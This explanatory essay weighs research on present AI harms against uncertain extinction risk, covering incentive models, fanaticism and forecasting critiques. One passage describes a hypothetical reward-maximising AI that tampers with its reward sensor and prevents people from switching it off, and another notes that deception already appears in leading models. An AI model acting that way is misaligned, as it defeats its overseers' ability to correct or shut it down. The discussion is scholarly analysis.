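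B's expected harm is eight times A's, but B is only a tenth as tractable, so it would rank below A if both problems had the same number of researchers. B ranks above A because it has half as many. Neglect, which Prunkl and Whittlestone gave as their own reason, can therefore decide a ranking even when scale and probability get most of the attention.

The two averages also describe very different prospects. The researcher on A can expect to help roughly 1,000 people. If B is all or nothing, the researcher on B has a one-in-five-million chance of sparing all 8 billion. Comparing the prospects by their averages assumes that tiny probabilities of vast harm should count in full, an assumption that some people dispute.

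Logarithmic returns are an assumption too, and a poor one for problems that hardly anyone studies. If B had a single researcher, the formula would imply that adding a second spares 800,000 people. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a different pattern for research in general, in which returns start slowly, speed up once a critical mass of researchers has gathered, and level off as the field fills up. On that curve, the first few people to take up a neglected problem achieve very little. A researcher who picks B because it is neglected is therefore betting that it already has a critical mass or that others will follow her.

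### When nobody knows the probability

If the probability of B is 0.5% instead of 1%, one more researcher on B spares 800 people and A comes first. The ranking changes at 0.625%. To use the ranking, a researcher would have to know whether the probability is above or below that threshold, and there are no past cases of B from which to estimate it. Expert estimates are too rough to help, since the median answers to AI Impacts' differently worded extinction questions differed by a factor of two.

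Tractability enters the formula in the same way, so halving k for problem B also reduces its value to 800. Someone working on A can check whether an intervention helped and revise k, but nobody has observed research preventing B's catastrophe. If the probability and tractability of B could each be half or double the values in the table, one more researcher would spare between 400 and 6,400 people.

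She may still have reason to choose B. If she considers 0.5%, 1% and 2% equally likely, she can use their average of about 1.2%, which raises B's value to nearly 1,900. The average is above 1% because doubling a probability adds more than halving it takes away. But she has no better evidence for those three estimates than for the original 1%. An equally careful colleague who has read the same literature might consider 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% equally likely. His average would be 0.53%, giving B a value of about 850, so he should choose A.

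The harm from choosing wrongly also depends on the true probability. If it is 0.5%, a researcher who chose B has spared 200 fewer people than she could have. If it is 2%, a researcher who chose A has spared 2,200 fewer. The ranking is least reliable near the tipping point, but a mistake there also does the least harm, so a researcher can reasonably decide on other grounds. For example, someone who would be twice as productive on A as on B should choose A even if she accepts the 1% estimate, because she would spare 2,000 people there instead of 1,600. It may also be worth paying a few people to estimate the probability before hundreds of others base their career choices on it.

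### Racing for a big problem

So far the researcher has cared only about how many people her work spares. She also needs publications, a job and the respect of colleagues, and these needs can lead her to choose a different problem even if her expectations stay the same. Economists, biologists and philosophers have modeled how such rewards affect what scientists work on, but their models describe science in general and are not measurements of AI researchers.

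Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, start with one big problem that every scientist in a field recognises as important. Each scientist either carries on with everyday research or joins a race to solve the problem. Whoever solves it first gets a prize V and the others get nothing. Joining requires a fixed investment F, in equipment or in learning new techniques. Scientists in the race also give up other work, losing x per unit of time for each unit of "scientific capital".

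Scientific capital (h) covers ability, money, staff and connections. A scientist with twice as much of it is twice as likely to solve the problem at any given moment, while a higher difficulty (d) slows everyone down. If H is the combined capital of everyone in the race, including her own, her chance of winning is h/H and the race lasts d/H on average. Her expected payoff is therefore:

V × h/H − h × x × d/H − F

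She joins if this is at least zero. Her decision depends on who else is racing, since each new competitor raises H and lowers her chance of winning.

Bergstrom and colleagues illustrate the rule with three scholars racing to decode an ancient sequence of symbols. Alice has a capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. The prize is 20, the difficulty 5, the cost of time 1 and the entry cost 4. If Alice and Bob race, their expected payoffs are 6 and 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. Alice and Carol could also form a stable pair that keeps Bob out, but Bergstrom and colleagues consider this less plausible because Carol has more to lose than Bob from entering by mistake. More generally, the scientists with the most capital enter and the rest stay with their usual work.

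This need not be good for society. Bob enters because he has a one-in-three chance of the prize, but that chance is taken entirely from Alice's. Society gains only a faster solution, which arrives after a third of a unit of time on average instead of half. Ignoring any discount for later benefits, this justifies his entry cost only if a solution is worth more than 24 per unit of time to society. If it is worth less, too many people have joined. Too few join when society badly needs a solution but the field offers little prestige for it. This could well be true of Problem B, because most of the people it threatens have no say in who gets a professorship.

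Sharing results early can also reduce participation. In another example, two microbiologists face a problem with two stages, and the second is costly and earns less credit. If they can publish the first stage separately, both compete for it, but the weaker one then drops out. If only the full solution earns credit, both stay to the end. The benefit to society is higher in that case (55.28 against 51.03), even though neither shares results along the way.

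The model fits problem B less well than it fits decoding a text. It assumes that everyone agrees the problem is important, knows how hard it is, and will recognise a solution. For advanced AI, researchers disagree about all three points. Bergstrom and colleagues also compare only one big problem with ordinary work, and leave the choice among several big problems to later research.

### Visible results and safe projects

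A project can also fail when it has no rivals. Suppose that a project on A yields a publishable result with probability 0.8 and a project on B with probability 0.3. These numbers are also invented, and they are unrelated to the 1% chance of a catastrophe. A study of an unlikely disaster can be very likely to yield a publishable result, while an attempt to remove bias from a hiring system can easily fail.

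A risk-neutral researcher, who cares only about her average reward, compares 0.8 times the credit for success on A with 0.3 times the credit for success on B. She chooses B only if success there brings her more than about 2.7 times as much credit. If credit were proportional to the number of people spared, B would bring only 1.6 times as much, and she would choose A even though she agrees with every number in the table that ranked B first.

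The credit a success has to earn also rises with the time a project takes. In *The credit incentive to be a maverick* (Heesen, 2019), expected credit per unit of time is the impact of a success multiplied by its probability and by the speed of the work. If the project on B takes twice as long, a success has to earn roughly 5.3 times the credit.

Most people also dislike gambling with their livelihood, and Gross and Bergstrom, in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), explain why scientific communities do little to compensate researchers for the risk. Colleagues can see what a researcher publishes, but not how hard she worked or how risky her project was. If she publishes nothing, they cannot tell whether a risky project failed or she made little effort. To encourage effort, the community has to give greater rewards to people who publish than to people who don't, which penalises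 anyone whose risky project fails.

The community could make up for this by rewarding major discoveries very generously. Researchers would then take more risks, but many would get little reward for their work. Scientists largely set their own norms for hiring and prestige, and they prefer to spread rewards more evenly, even though this leads to safer research. In a numerical example by Gross and Bergstrom, average output is highest, at 0.25, when half of all projects fail. Under the rewards that researchers prefer, they work less hard and take fewer risks, and average output falls by about a fifth, to 0.203.

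The same example assumes that a researcher values rewards by their square root, so that four times the reward is worth only twice as much to her. She would then need about seven times the credit from B, rather than 2.7 times, before she gave up A.

Gross and Bergstrom's proof that rewards discourage risk covers only the case in which effort affects just the chance of publishing. A second numerical example, in which effort also improves the published results, supports the same conclusion. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single project. In practice, a researcher can protect herself by combining a safe project on A with a risky one on B. The problem would disappear if colleagues could observe effort, because the community could then give everyone who worked hard the same reward, whatever they found. An institute that knows its staff well may come closer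 to this than a field whose members know each other mainly through publications.

### Competition for scarce prizes

Scarce rewards can have the opposite effect. The preprint *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models researchers who compete for a limited number of equal prizes, such as faculty jobs. Each researcher chooses a project by its probability of success, and riskier projects are worth more when they succeed. The prizes go to the most valuable successes.

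If all the other researchers choose projects with the same probability of success, one researcher can do better by choosing a slightly riskier project. Her chance of success is only slightly lower, and if she succeeds she beats everyone else. The others have the same reason to take more risk, until the chance of failure becomes too high to be worth it. In a very large field, everyone ends up with a probability of success equal to the number of prizes divided by the number of competitors. With three jobs for every ten candidates, this is 0.3, the same as for the project on B. The researcher who preferred A for its steady output now has reason to prefer B, since one more ordinary paper will not get her a job.

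Researchers with a secure position can opt out of competing for elite journals. Gross and Bergstrom model this as a choice between an elite journal, which can take a quarter of the field's papers, and a specialist journal that accepts any successful study. If publishing in the elite journal is worth twice as much as publishing in the specialist one, half the field aims for it with projects that succeed half the time, and the other half chooses safe projects. At three times the value, three-quarters of the field aims for it, with a one-in-three chance of success. At four times or more, everyone aims for it, with a one-in-four chance of success.

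A supervisor and her junior colleague may therefore disagree about a project even if they expect it to have the same impact. Gross and Bergstrom compare a postdoctoral researcher competing with nine others for three jobs and an assistant professor competing with nine others for nine promotions. The postdoctoral researcher has reason to consider projects with less than a one-in-three chance of success, but the assistant professor does not.

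Competition encourages researchers to take risks only to the extent that judges can tell a great result from a good one. If assessments were random, everyone would choose the safest project available. Hiring committees can judge fairly well whether an audit found bias in a hiring system, but they have no way to measure how much a paper reduced the chance of losing control over a future AI system. Competition may therefore draw fewer people to problems like B than the basic model suggests. However, committees also reward novelty and excitement, which may favor work on extreme risks.

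The theory alone does not show whether caution or competition has the stronger effect. Carnehl and Schneider cite a study of biomedical chemistry by Foster and colleagues (2015), who found that conservative research strategies were more common than risky ones. The balance may not be the same in AI, where the job market and publishing habits are different.

### When everyone chooses the better option

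These researchers all ask which choice is best for themselves or for the world, given what others are doing. Kitcher asked how a whole community should divide its efforts, and argued that the community can do badly when every member sensibly chooses the option that looks best.

He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and they all agree that X-rays are more likely to work. Being rational, they all use X-rays. But only guesswork would have succeeded, so they still don't know the structure, which they would all have learned if a few of them had stubbornly built models instead.

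Suppose there are 100 chemists and each method has diminishing returns. Kitcher writes the chance that a method succeeds with n people as p × (1 − e^(−cn)), where p is its chance with unlimited effort and c is how quickly its chance approaches p as people are added. Suppose also that p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for guesswork, that c is 0.05 for both (these values are invented), and, as Kitcher assumes, that at most one method can work. With everyone on X-rays, the chance of success is about 60%. With 57 on X-rays and 43 on guesswork, it rises to about 83%, because those 43 chemists would have added little to the chance that X-rays succeed.

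Ambition can bring about nearly the same division. If the chemists want a prize that goes to one person in the successful group, each has reason to avoid a crowded method. With the numbers above, they settle at 72 and 28, and the chance of success is about 81%. A community of people who care only about fame is therefore much more likely to succeed than one in which everyone follows the best method.

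This does not always work. If guesswork needs a critical mass, the first chemist to switch gains nothing and everyone stays with X-rays. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. He also suggested that stubbornness, personal loyalties and devotion to political causes may help a community by keeping some of its members on unpopular work. His example was Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysical arguments seemed to rule it out.

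The same reasoning applies to the 1,500 researchers on problems A and B. If they all look at the table, see that 1,600 is more than 1,000 and move to B, nobody is left to work on A, where the harm is certain to occur. If they move one at a time and recalculate, each move lowers the value of joining B and raises the value of working on A. They should stop when 833 people work on A and 667 on B, because one more researcher would then spare 1,200 people on either problem.

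Uncertainty about the probability also matters less for the community than for a single researcher. If B's probability is 0.5%, the best division is 1,071 people on A and 429 on B. Halving the probability reversed the ranking for a single researcher, but it moves only 238 of the community's 1,500 people from B to A. A field whose members disagree about the probability may come close to a good division without planning to, though their disagreements may not be the right size.

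Kitcher wrote about rival methods and theories for answering a single question, but A and B are separate problems. Chemists who disagree about methods still want the same molecule, whereas people who disagree about A and B may not agree that sparing a person from one harm counts the same as sparing a person from the other. Without that common measure, the community has no best way to divide its effort between the two problems.

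Heesen doubts that credit can produce a good mix of risk-takers and cautious researchers. In his model, a scientist's own predisposition determines which kind of work earns her the most credit, and changing the rewards does not alter the mix. In the 2025 contest model, by contrast, a more valuable prize draws more people into risky work. Heesen's scientists earn credit independently of what anyone else does, whereas in the contest a success is worth more to a researcher when her rivals fail.

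Moving between problems is also harder than moving between methods. Kitcher noted that the difficulty of retraining may prevent scientists from spreading themselves well across fields. A specialist in auditing hiring systems might need years to become useful on problem B, and by then the number of people working on it and the best estimate of its probability may have changed.

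## The case for putting extreme but uncertain impacts first

Some researchers and funders would choose problem B, the unlikely catastrophe, although they know that nobody can measure its probability. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm would be vast or irreversible.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Work done beforehand can lower that probability.
4. Few people are doing this work.
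5. The work therefore deserves priority.

No single premise is enough to make the case. Researchers have no reason to change jobs to work on a vast harm if nobody can prevent it, or if thousands of people are already working on it. Together, the premises must also be strong enough to make this work more valuable than the alternatives, which depends on how much one more researcher would add.

### Harm, probability and neglect

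Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how bad extinction would be. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw a much larger one between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation could continue for perhaps a billion years. Bostrom calculated that if Earth stays habitable for that long and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 (ten million billion) more people could live lives of normal length.

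Bostrom reported that people who had examined existential risk typically estimated the total risk this century, from all causes, at 10% to 20%, and he warned that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. He took them seriously because humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with technologies that don't exist yet. The lack of a record removes a reason for confidence, but it isn't evidence of danger.

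Writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky made a more specific case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, a figure he considered moderately robust, and said he could defend 1% with much more confidence. Both figures are the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that it causes a disaster. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely. If, for example, transformative AI had a 10% chance of causing such an accident once it existed, the risk over those 20 years would be about 1% (10% of 10%).

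Two years after he and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni, Allan Dafoe wrote the Oxford agenda that announced a focus on extreme risks. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) cautioned that this focus did not necessarily mean that extreme dangers were probable or that they were the most important ones. He chose them over moderate risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes, so his agenda assumes that priority without defending it.

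Dafoe explains that others might neglect these risks because the harm would spread across borders and generations. No company or country would suffer all of it, so each has too little reason to prevent it. His centre, GovAI, had five full-time researchers in 2018 and described the subject as highly neglected. But a subject can quickly stop being neglected. If returns are logarithmic, one more researcher adds a hundredth as much to a field of 500 as to a field of five. Karnofsky already worried in 2016 that AI companies and academics might end up doing all the useful work themselves, which would make his grants unnecessary.

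### Acting before the effects are clear

The premise that early work can help depends on timing, which the Collingridge dilemma makes hard to get right. By the time people can see a technology's effects, companies, laws and habits have grown up around it and made it hard to change. Before then, people have to rely on foresight, which can be poor. Dafoe gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901, two years before they built their first aeroplane, that men would not fly for fifty years.

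With most technologies, society can wait for evidence and correct mistakes later. An employer can withdraw a biased hiring system, although this does little for the people it has already rejected. A permanent catastrophe would leave nobody able to correct the mistake, so people who fear one have to act while they still know little about the risk. The University of Cambridge piece describes a milder form of this problem, in which mistakes become more damaging and harder to fix as AI systems enter more important parts of society, such as critical infrastructure.

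The dilemma also supports an objection, because if nobody can foresee the effects, early researchers may prepare for the wrong technology. Karnofsky once gave this objection considerable weight because he expected AI methods to change so much that current technical work would probably become irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because the scenario that worried him, a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, left less time for methods to change. Conversations with researchers also convinced him that some problems were worth studying however long transformative AI took to arrive.

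One of these problems concerns systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A sufficiently capable system could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then preventing people from switching the system off or repairing it. A system might discover this strategy only after learning a lot about the real world, so it could pass every test before then. Researchers can look for designs without this flaw before anyone builds such a system.

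Karnofsky added that funding would bring more skilled people into the field, which could help later even if their first projects failed. This is his hardest reason to refute, but it would also justify funding almost any competent research on roughly the right subject. He still had reservations that the work might be futile, and he thought it would be easy to do harm, for example by encouraging exaggerated media coverage that led to premature regulation.

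### Future generations or people alive today

One version of the argument relies on the value of future generations. The other counts only people alive today, so it holds only if powerful AI arrives soon enough to affect them.

| | Future generations | People alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at stake | At least 10^16 on Bostrom's estimate | About 8 billion |
| Whose lives count | Possible future people as much as living ones | Living people |
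| Probability of the harm | Can be minute | Has to be large enough to compete with present harms |
| Arrival of dangerous AI | Any time, if work now can help | Within a few decades |

Bostrom calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the same reduction saves 80 lives on average. One more researcher on problem A saves about 1,000, so a project on extinction would have to lower the risk by 12.5 times as much to save as many.

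Bostrom's figure depends on the moral assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place or whether the person would have existed anyway. Someone who sees no duty to bring new people into existence can reject the figure of 10^16 future lives and still worry about the 8 billion people alive today.

Even people who accept Bostrom's assumptions may not put extinction first. His "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, reply that the rule assumes the future will be either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. If many futures fall in between, work on the values, institutions and distributions of power that could become locked in may do as much good as preventing existential catastrophe.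 Concern for future generations could therefore lead a researcher to study lasting inequality from today's AI systems rather than loss of control.

The version of the argument that counts only people alive today avoids these disputes, but it requires the catastrophe to be more likely and to come sooner. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone when it becomes transformative, and 7 billion of today's 8 billion people will still be alive in 20 years but only 1 billion in 80. The expected loss among people alive today is 350 million lives if transformative AI arrives in 20 years and 50 million if it arrives in 80. Bostrom counts all future lives, so for him the date makes almost no difference to the size of the loss.

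In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date by which machines have an even chance of beating humans at every task moved five years closer between 2023 and 2024. Forecasters still disagree widely. Hubinger sees a serious chance of extinction within a decade, while most of AAAI's respondents doubted that current approaches would scale to AGI.

Shifting the forecast for dangerous AI systems by five years hardly changes how many people alive today would be affected. It has more effect on whether early work can help. If dangerous systems arrive soon, research on current systems is more likely to apply to them, but slow projects, such as training a new generation of researchers, may finish too late. Shorter forecasts also attract more people to the subject, which makes it less neglected.

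### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Bostrom estimates that if most future minds run on computers, there could be at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion people for certain. Someone who followed this reasoning would let a billion people die to achieve a reduction in risk too small for anyone to detect.

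Philosophers call this attitude fanaticism. A fanatic believes that a tiny chance of doing good is better than doing any given amount of good for certain, provided the possible good is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story that the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* retells. A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim hands over five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if he names a large enough number, the expected deaths outweigh the money. Bostrom later turned the story into a dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which the mugger has heard that Pascal always maximises expected utility, measured in happy days of life. Pascal doubts that the mugger will keep his promises, but the mugger can always promise enough happy days to outweigh that doubt.

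Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues in *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) that anyone who rejects it has to turn down attractive trade-offs. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 people for certain. She would probably prefer a 99% chance of saving a million. Each further trade reduces her chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of people by a thousand. After about 2,300 trades, she has a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving anyone. To avoid this, she has to refuse a trade that looks as good as the ones she accepted.

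A donor could ignore every probability below some cutoff, but then a tiny difference in probability could decide whether an enormous benefit counts in full or not at all. Wilkinson adds that rejecting fanaticism can make a choice depend on distant events that it doesn't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. For example, if additional value matters less in a world that already contains a lot of it, the donor would need to know how well the Egyptians lived before choosing a charity.

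Accepting fanaticism leads to problems too. Harris's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper compares spending £1,500 on mosquito nets, which will very probably save a life, with spending it on computer simulations of brains, which could let valuable life continue indefinitely. The simulations are probably physically impossible, but a fanatic would still fund them if the possible benefit were large enough. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude "recklessness" and its alternative "timidity", and find serious problems with both. Reckless theories, for instance, value even the tiniest chance of an infinite benefit above any certain finite benefit.

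People who worry about AI can mostly avoid this dispute, because a probability of several per cent is too high to be Pascalian. AI Impacts' median answers were of that size, and people routinely insure against much less likely events. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* makes a related complaint, that people have started calling any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes "Pascal's mugging".

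This reply works better for a whole field than for one researcher. With the numbers in the earlier table, one more researcher on B has a one-in-five-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, while doubling the field from 500 people to 1,000 would have about a one-in-14,000 chance of preventing it. If the catastrophe had a probability of 5% instead of 1%, these chances would be one in a million and about one in 2,900. One researcher's chance is still tiny, but so is one voter's chance of deciding a national election, and few people consider it fanatical to vote.

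The reply also works only if the probability matters to her. If she would continue because 10^16 lives are at stake, even after learning that the true probability was one in a billion, she still has to defend fanaticism.

### Pulling weak estimates towards a prior

Five years before he made the case for working on AI, Karnofsky thought many people were taking rough guesses about charities too literally. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had met many people who thought that the best charities to support must be those working to prevent sudden human extinction, since any imaginable chance of success would be enough. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky used the example of two restaurants, one with three reviews, all five stars, and another with 200 reviews that average 4.75. The second is probably the safer choice.

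His remedy was to start with a prior, which is what a person would expect before seeing the estimate, and to adjust it only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate does something similar by adding ten reviews at the average score, 3.66 out of 5, to each beer's actual reviews. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70.

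Research problems don't come with a number of reviews, so GiveWell used the expected size of the error instead. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If both the prior and the error follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

adjusted value = (prior/p² + estimate/e²) / (1/p² + 1/e²)

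Here p is the standard deviation of the prior and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. Suppose a researcher expects that one more person working on a typical problem would spare 500 people, with a standard deviation of 500. The table applies this prior to problems A and B, using invented values for e.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| People spared by one more researcher, before adjustment | 1,000 | 1,600 |
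| Standard deviation of the error | 100 | 1,600 |
| Weight given to the estimate | 96% | 9% |
| People spared, after adjustment | 981 | 598 |

Problem A now ranks first, even though neither estimate is biased. The same formula gives a reason to refuse the mugger if the error grows in proportion to the size of his claim. With a prior of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claim of 10 with an error of 10 adjusts to about 0.1, while a claim of 100 with an error of 100 adjusts to about 0.01, so the larger threat deserves less attention.

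Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give another reason to distrust the top of a ranking. People who take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed, because an option often ranks first partly because its value was overestimated. *Error adjusted expected value* (2011) applies Karnofsky's argument to technologies that might destroy the world. On this view, a rough guess of X% for such a technology deserves less weight than a well-established X% chance of an asteroid impact.

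In the comments on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but disputed the shape of the prior. A bell curve makes values far from the average almost impossible, and Ord thought it was the wrong curve for cases like the mugger's. The ranking also depends on the prior's width. If research problems differ in value much more than the example assumes, with a standard deviation of 5,000 instead of 500, B's adjusted value is about 1,500 and B ranks first again. Karnofsky conceded that formal priors are hard to justify, and he relied partly on intuition.

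Bostrom points out that an analysis can also err by making a catastrophe seem too unlikely. Suppose an analysis puts the probability at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the probability is 1%. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original figure. Sceptics who start from a very low probability therefore have to allow for error too.

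Karnofsky's 2016 case is compatible with his 2011 argument. He relied on a probability of at least 10% for the technology rather than any imaginable chance, said how robust he thought that estimate was, and sought out sceptics among the 25 AI researchers he and his colleagues interviewed. Such interviews reduce error only if the people interviewed formed their views independently. Karnofsky acknowledged this risk by listing an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

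### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think estimates of extinction risk from AI are too weak even to adjust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they grant that a well-founded estimate of 10% over a few decades would make preventing extinction a top priority for society, and that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic measures. But they argue that nobody has a sound basis for either figure.

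A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction through AI. She can also derive one from theory. Astronomers combine theory with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. She therefore has to rely on her own judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%.

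This difference could determine which problem a researcher chooses. In the earlier example, B overtakes A at 0.625%. The experts' median is above that threshold and the forecasters' median is below it, even though the two groups spent months trying to persuade each other.

Track records can't show which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who always reports it and one who never gives an answer below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, so a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

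Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful for policy. One argument for publishing forecasts is that others can check who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as benchmark scores, but success there is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill at estimating extinction risk.

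A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a stronger objection, that uncertainty about existential risk also counts against their own position. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate it, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks whether those policies should also help if it were high.

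Unreliable estimates also need not involve the tiny probabilities of Pascal's mugging. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates allowed for uncertainties spanning several orders of magnitude and still estimated about a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, which is far too high to dismiss as Pascalian. But the figure is still a guess that depends heavily on the method, and an AI researcher who rejects the method has no reason to accept the figure.

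Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. Governments that restrict people's freedom owe them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and a guess is not one. They do not object to academic forecasting and say it may help private decision makers. A researcher who chooses B on a rough estimate mainly risks her own time, so she needs less evidence than a government that wants to halt AI development. If she asks for public money, she must persuade people who do not share her estimate.

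## The case for putting better-understood impacts first

A researcher who distrusts every estimate of extinction risk still needs a reason to choose problem A, the harm that AI systems already cause. Four reasons are common, and people often run them together:

- Researchers can check their progress against real cases.
- Nobody can usefully work on what nobody understands.
- People whom AI harms now, or who are worst off, have a stronger claim to help.
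- Present harms may grow or become permanent.

It matters which of these reasons a researcher relies on, because new evidence about advanced AI could overturn the claim that nobody understands it, but not a moral view about whom to help first.

### Checking progress against real cases

Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems in use. One of their examples was a machine-learning technique for predicting which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as having needed further care, and the system classed them as low-risk.

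Researchers could find this error and test a correction because they had the records and could compare the system's advice with what doctors already knew. Crawford and Calo also cite research on an algorithm that Chicago used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. The research found that the algorithm made those people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime, which is a finding a city can act on.

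However, a harm can be present without being well understood. Crawford and Calo wrote that there were no agreed methods for assessing the sustained effects of AI systems on human populations. They wanted researchers from law, sociology, anthropology and other fields to trace a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. An auditor can count the defendants whom a risk score wrongly flags, but it is much harder to find out how ten years of such scores affect a neighbourhood. Crawford and Calo were therefore arguing, in part, for studying effects that are already present but still uncertain.

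A measure can also record progress on only the easiest part of a problem. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make harmful statements about a group of people. The model still shows subtler biases in the words and ideas it associates with that group. A researcher who tested only for open insults would conclude that the problem was solved.

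### Working on what nobody understands

In an interview with the news site Fusion, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, granted that overpopulation on Mars might be a serious problem in hundreds of years. But he said "it's just not productive to work on that right now", and he said the same of stopping AI from turning evil. Robohub (2015) republished the interview that February, and the original is still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*.

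He argued that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he saw no path to it from the software he was building. The first claim has lost support, since AI Impacts' surveys point to powerful AI within decades rather than centuries. The second has weakened too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of catastrophe, write that some deception has already appeared in leading AI models and that developers routinely test for it. Researchers can therefore study deception now, although nobody knows how well the results will apply to far more capable systems.

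Ng was also explaining his own choice rather than telling others what to do. Fortune (2016) reported that when he repeated the comparison in March 2016, he said he did not object to committees that studied killer robots but did not want to be on one. He also did not limit his concern to harms that had already happened, since his bigger worry was that machines would displace workers much faster than industrialisation had.

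Narayanan and Kapoor give a more careful version of the objection. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero but further observation or research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor think more observation is unlikely to settle the risk of nuclear war, because it depends on future events that nobody can know.

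They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, and they doubt that a misaligned system could get far enough to cause a disaster. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations require a system to perform well on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones.

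On this definition, however, a speculative risk is a good subject for research. Astronomers dealt with YR4 by measuring it, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect research to show whether the assumptions behind the paperclip scenario hold.

### The claims of people harmed now

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, replied in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They objected that the letter addressed hypothetical risks but none of the ongoing harms, such as worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the people most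 affected to have a say, including migrants subjected to "digital border walls" and workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs.

This position can rest on either of two moral ideas. One is that people who have been wronged are owed a remedy, and nobody can yet owe one to the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened. The other is that help should go first to those who are worst off. Neither idea depends on forecasts, so the traumatised workers would have the same claim even if every forecaster agreed that AI had a 20% chance of causing extinction.

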